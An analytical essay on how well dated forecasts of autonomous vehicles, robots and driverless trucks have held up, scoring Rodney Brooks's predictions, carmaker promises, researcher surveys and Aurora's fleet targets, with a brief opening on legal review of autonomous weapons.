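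Existing law sets sensible standards for an attack, but does little to make armies show that an autonomous weapon can meet them. Many countries must review the legality of new weapons, but each does its own review and need not publish it. New rules could limit how far and how long a drone may search, and require armies to record what they authorised it to attack. Compliance with these rules would be easier to check than a general promise of human control, because investigators could compare the order given before launch with the place and time of the strike.

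## How dated forecasts of autonomy have scored

The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons may have been right, most of Musk's dates for Tesla were wrong, and UBS expected too few humanoids in 2026. To find out whether forecasters of autonomy are usually too optimistic, and why, we need forecasts that could clearly have failed.

### What a forecast needs

We can score a forecast only if it gives a date, a threshold and a rule for partial success. In a set of predictions for 2016, VanderMey wrote in *Prediction* (2015) that General Motors planned to launch Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system, within 12 months. The system launched in 2017, so the plan missed its date. She also wrote that a Japanese venture, Robot Taxi, might do without a human driver, but we can't score that forecast because "might" is consistent with either outcome.

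A forecaster also has to decide in advance how to count near misses. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 interview, Brooks describes a "driverless" taxi in Tokyo that made four round trips a day on one fixed route, with a person in the driver's seat. Without a rule for such cases, optimists and sceptics can disagree about whether the taxi counts as a success or a failure.

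A forecast is more informative if it includes a probability. Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a carmaker gives its launch a 90% chance and the launch does not happen, the carmaker scores 0.81. A sceptic who said 10% scores 0.01, and somebody who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25. Hardly any executives have attached probabilities to their promises about autonomy, so we can check whether their dates were right but not whether their confidence was reasonable.

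### Were there self-driving cars by 2020?

| What "self-driving car" means | By the end of 2020 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle that steers itself on a freeway with people on board | Yes, since 1987 | Yes |
| A taxi with nobody at the wheel in a mapped suburban area | Yes | Yes |
| A taxi with nobody at the wheel across much of San Francisco | No | Yes |
| A taxi service that never needs advice from remote staff | No | No |
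| A private car that drives itself wherever a person could | No | No |

Ernst Dickmanns' team in Munich built the 1987 vehicle, a van that drove 20 km on a public freeway at 90 km/h. Waymo ran the suburban taxis. According to MishTalk's *Commercial Driverless Taxis Have Arrived*, the early driverless rides were free and covered only parts of Chandler, Mesa and Tempe in Arizona. Waymo opened the service to the public in 2020.

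Most people who heard in 2016 that self-driving cars would arrive by 2020 probably imagined a car they could buy. By that definition the forecast was wrong, and six years later they still can't buy one. A less exciting forecast, of self-driving taxis in an Arizona suburb by 2020, would have been right.

### A forecaster who keeps score

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about vehicles, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave most of them a "no earlier than" date, meaning he did not expect the event before then. A few also had a "by" date. He said his milestones for driverless vehicles referred to viable businesses rather than demonstrations.

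The table lists his main predictions about autonomous vehicles and robots, with the position he had reached by the scorecard of January 2026.

| Milestone | No earlier than | By | Position by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | | Right, but too optimistic |
| Such a lane with faster, closely spaced cars that communicate | 2024 | | Right |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours and weather | 2021 | | Right |
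| Such taxis in 10 major US cities, with drivers at other times | 2025 | | Had not happened |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | | Open; unlikely to happen sooner |
| Driverless parcel vehicles in part of a major US city | 2023 | | Had not happened |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | | Right |
| Driverless taxis between any two addresses in part of a major US city | 2032 | | Seems to have happened, but with remote help |
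| Major city reserves an area for driverless cars | 2027 | 2031 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | 2040 | Open; very slow progress |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home | 2026 (laboratory), 2030 (product) | | No laboratory demonstration |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | | Open; no general solution in sight |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 (laboratory), 2028 (in use) | | No demonstration |

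Brooks describes his whole record, which includes predictions about electric cars and space travel, as pretty good but "a little too optimistic". That fits some of the predictions in the table well and others poorly.

Eight of the "no earlier than" dates had arrived by January 2026, and by his account none of the events had happened before its date. Such dates are easy to get right, since a forecaster who answered "not before 2050" to every question would have done equally well on these eight. Only two of the milestones in the table have a "by" date, which could prove too optimistic.

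If we instead treat his earliest dates as estimates of when things would happen, most were too early. Nobody has reserved a freeway lane for driverless cars, and the parcel-carrying robot he thought might reach the laboratory in 2025 has not appeared. He had also hoped for more progress on robots that help elderly people.

Brooks expected driverless taxis to start with fixed stops, and he did not expect a service between arbitrary addresses before 2032. At the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo had what looked like such a service in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he had predicted. Averaging his errors therefore hides that he was too optimistic about robots and special roads but, on the usual definition of "driverless", much too pessimistic about taxis.

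Brooks also got the order wrong. He admits in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) that he may have projected onto the industry his own view of how to get driverless cars sooner, with separate lanes and garages free of people. Waymo taught its cars to share ordinary streets with everybody else, which is technically harder but doesn't require a city to give up road space.

Even the success of his first taxi prediction depends on how its wording is read. Waymo's 2020 service covered part of Mesa, which has more residents than Miami. If "major city" means one of the 100 biggest, as it does in his prediction about 50 cities, a driverless taxi service reached one before 2021. He could exclude that service because it was not yet a viable business, but the same rule might exclude every robotaxi service since then. Cruise, for example, had about 32 cars in San Francisco in 2022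 and was losing $5 million a day, or about $156,000 per car.

In July 2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) declared several open predictions correct before their dates had arrived. One was that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028, and his reasoning seems sound. Waymo had 13 operating areas in November, Tesla had eight cities without a driver on board and Zoox had two. Even if none of these overlapped and all were among the 100 biggest cities, the total would be 23, which would have to more than double in 2027 to prove him wrong.

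### Should remote help count against a driverless taxi?

Brooks denies that Waymo's service disproves his 2032 prediction, because people sometimes instruct the cars remotely. An obvious objection is that he tightened the definition after the cars arrived, since SAE International's Level 4 allows remote assistance.

The record partly supports Brooks. In his January 2019 review, before Waymo offered public rides without a driver, he wrote that "driverless" meant nobody in the vehicle and nobody operating it remotely. But advising a car remotely is different from operating it, and his wording doesn't clearly rule out advice.

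Brooks also argues that remote staff reduce the saving driverless taxis were supposed to bring, which was that a company would no longer pay a driver for every car. He cites reports that these staff give the cars input once every one to two miles. Gig workers reduce the saving too, and he reports that they get around $20 to close a door that a passenger left open.

Waymo's later figures make that rate hard to believe for its present fleet. Even if its roughly 70 assistants were never idle, they would have at most 11 seconds for each request at one request per mile, and 21 seconds at one every two miles. Waymo has one assistant for about 43 cars, so remote advice also costs far less than a driver in each car. The economic argument is stronger if it includes everyone who cleans, charges, tows and repairs the cars, but a taxi with a human driver needs some of that work too.

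Brooks has since agreed to count services with remote help for the 50-city prediction, because "the world has changed out from under me". This is fair-minded of him, since it makes that prediction easier to refute. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it as eight years too pessimistic, unless he insisted on literally arbitrary addresses. He has some grounds to insist, since he reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that in August 2026 a Waymo dropped him somewhere other than his house, even after more than 20 minutes with customer support.

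### What the carmakers promised

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions by senior executives that he collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks reports that none of them has come true, even late. A single shared mistake could explain nearly all of these failures, since the companies faced the same technical problem and watched one another. If the predictions had been independent, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of all 18 failing would have been about 1 in 262,000.

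Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021. Ford and Volkswagen backed a company called Argo, then closed it in 2022 after spending $3.6 billion, according to Brooks. Jaguar Land Rover's promise of fully autonomous cars by 2024 also failed. Neither company has a robotaxi service of any kind, so both forecasts failed whether or not remotely assisted cars count as autonomous.

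GM's forecast is harder to score. In 2017 the company told investors that it would run robotaxis in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but only late at night and in good weather. One could score the forecast as three years late or, since GM closed the service without running it at scale, as a failure.

The list probably exaggerates how badly companies forecast, because the news reports bold promises rather than cautious ones. Companies that already run a service have made more accurate short-term forecasts. Waymo promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then planned to go from five American cities to ten in 2026, and by November it had 13 operating areas. Waymo could base these dates on cities it had already opened, whereas Ford had no comparable experience in 2016.

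### Researchers' forecasts, and some that were too slow

Carmakers have something to sell, so it is useful to compare their forecasts with those of people who mostly don't. In 2016 AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and academic colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Three of the questions were about machines that move.

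| Milestone | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Missed |
| AI drives a truck better than people | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners over 5 km in a city | About 2028 | Not yet due, but may come early |

Robots outran the human field at the 2026 Beijing half-marathon, though that race was longer and may not have included the world's fastest runners. The researchers seem to have been too optimistic about handling cloth, which a robot has to do by feel, and too pessimistic about running, a repeated movement it can practise millions of times in simulation. Two or three milestones are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits what humanoid robots can do in 2026.

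In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of American ride-hailing trips in 2030 would use vehicles at Level 4 or above. The median answer was about 20%. The question is well made because it specifies a level of automation, a market and a year, and a demonstration alone cannot settle it. The 2030 figure will also show whether the experts were too cautious, which readers can rarely tell from a "no earlier than" forecast.

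Sceptics' forecasts sometimes fail within months. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real taxi service and that its cars without steering wheels were years away from realistic deployment. Tesla began paid Cybercab rides eight months later. By most readings, his deployment forecast was wrong, perhaps because Musk's long record of missed dates made the next one easy to dismiss. Brooks may still be right that the business cannot last, and federal regulators have not accepted the car's certification.

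### Driverless trucks

In 2021, Aurora planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023, but it didn't launch them until April 2025. Long-distance trucking had looked easy to automate because freeways have no crosswalks and few junctions. Aurora's forecasts from 2024 onward were more accurate, at least until it had to build trucks in large numbers.

| Forecast made | What Aurora expected | Outcome |
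|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Driverless launch in April 2025 | Met |
| Autumn 2024 | Fort Worth–Phoenix route in 2025 | Early 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | 10 driverless trucks by the end of 2025 | Met |
| Autumn 2025 | Hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026 | In doubt |
| September 2026 | More than 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030 | Open |

The 2024 forecasts come from Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*, and the one about ten trucks comes from Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Aurora had five trucks when it made that forecast (Trucking Dive, 2025), so it only had to double its fleet in a few months.

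Whether the ten trucks count as driverless also depends on the definition. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025) reports that they still carried an observer at the request of a manufacturing partner. The observer was not there to drive, but the trucks might still fail the test Brooks applies to Tesla, which excludes any service with a safety driver in a front seat. Aurora (2026) reports that bad weather constrained driverless runs in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025.

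Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) reports that Aurora cut the fleet in early 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for new hardware. In July, Aurora promised hundreds of driverless trucks that year. By September the plan was 200, with a partner due to fit out 20 a week in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug* (2026). Then parts arrived late and quality checks slowed assembly, and management now expects to reach its target rate in early December, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026). Four weeks at 20 a week would produce 80 trucks, so Aurora needs about 120 before then to reach 200.

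The 2030 target requires a much larger jump, from 200 trucks at the end of 2026 to 150 times as many. The fleet would have to grow 3.5-fold every year for four years if "by 2030" means the end of that year, or 5.3-fold every year for three years if it means the start.

Waymo's fleet grew from 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 to about 4,500 in November 2026, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that pace Aurora would have roughly 3,700 trucks at the end of 2030. Small fleets can grow faster than large ones, and Aurora plans cheaper hardware for mass production from 2027. Still, to meet the forecast it would have to add an average of 143 trucks a week for four years, seven times the rate it is struggling to reach.

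Aurora expects $5 billion in revenue in 2030, or about $167,000 per truck. Its trucks average 225,000 miles a year, so customers would pay about 74 cents a mile, which is a plausible price. But Aurora took in only $3 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). It needs many more trucks, and investors may have to pay for them for several years. Its shares fell 10% on the day it announced the 2030 target.

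### Why the dates were wrong

Brooks argues that people confuse four speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, hype can build within months, a finished product typically needs 20 years or more to spread, and a technology needs over 50 years to reshape the economy. Driverless cars fit this pattern well, since 33 years passed between Dickmanns' van and Waymo's public service.

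The theory is hard to refute, though, because its ranges are so wide. It also allows little for rapid growth like that of Ukraine's drones, which were once a minor tool but had nearly two million units built in 2024. The slides *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025) suggest a reason for such growth. Smartphones have made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters have made motors and battery cells cheap, and household appliances have brought the price of a capable motor controller down to $3. A machine made from such parts can spread quickly, but a driverless truck needs specialised sensors and backup brakes that no other industry makes by the million.

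Other explanations blame more specific mistakes. Forecasters may have extrapolated from demonstrations, or they may have underestimated rare events, few of which occur in a short drive without errors. In either case we would expect a working prototype followed by a long delay, so we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right. The two may also be one mistake described in different ways.

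They do predict that a developer who avoids difficult conditions will launch sooner, and this has happened repeatedly. Waymo started in dry suburbs with wide roads, Cruise ran at night when the streets were quiet, and Tesla chose slow streets in a few cities. Difficult conditions were much harder to avoid with Ford's idea of a mass-produced driverless car and Musk's promise to private owners.

Commercial incentives surely encouraged early dates, since an optimistic date helps a company raise money and sell cars, but they can't be the whole explanation. Ford and Volkswagen would hardly have put $3.6 billion into Argo if they had thought the promise was only advertising. Academic researchers with no product to sell were also too optimistic about laundry robots. To measure the effect of incentives, we would need to compare companies' public dates with their internal ones, which they rarely publish.

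If slow manufacturing or regulation were the main obstacle, companies would have working machines but lack the factories to build more or the permits to run them. In 2021, when many promises fell due, Waymo was already running driverless taxis in Arizona, so the law there did not stop Ford from doing the same. The main obstacle was that Ford's cars could not yet drive reliably enough by themselves. In 2026 Aurora has trucks that drive without a person but cannot build them fast enough, and Zoox waited four years between certifying its vehicle and getting an exemption to charge for rides. Aurora's account comes from its own management, which might prefer to blame a supplier rather than the software. Even so, the evidence lets us distinguish manufacturing and regulatory delays from technical ones fairly well, and it suggests that they matter most after the first service has started.

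Changing a definition can reverse the verdict on a forecast, even though it does not delay the machine. The effect is also the easiest to measure, because anyone can score the same forecast under two definitions. One of Brooks's taxi predictions is correct under one definition and eight years too pessimistic under another, while Ford's promise fails under both. For Aurora's 30,000 trucks, somebody should decide now whether a truck with an observer in the cab counts, and whether the deadline is the first or the last day of 2030.
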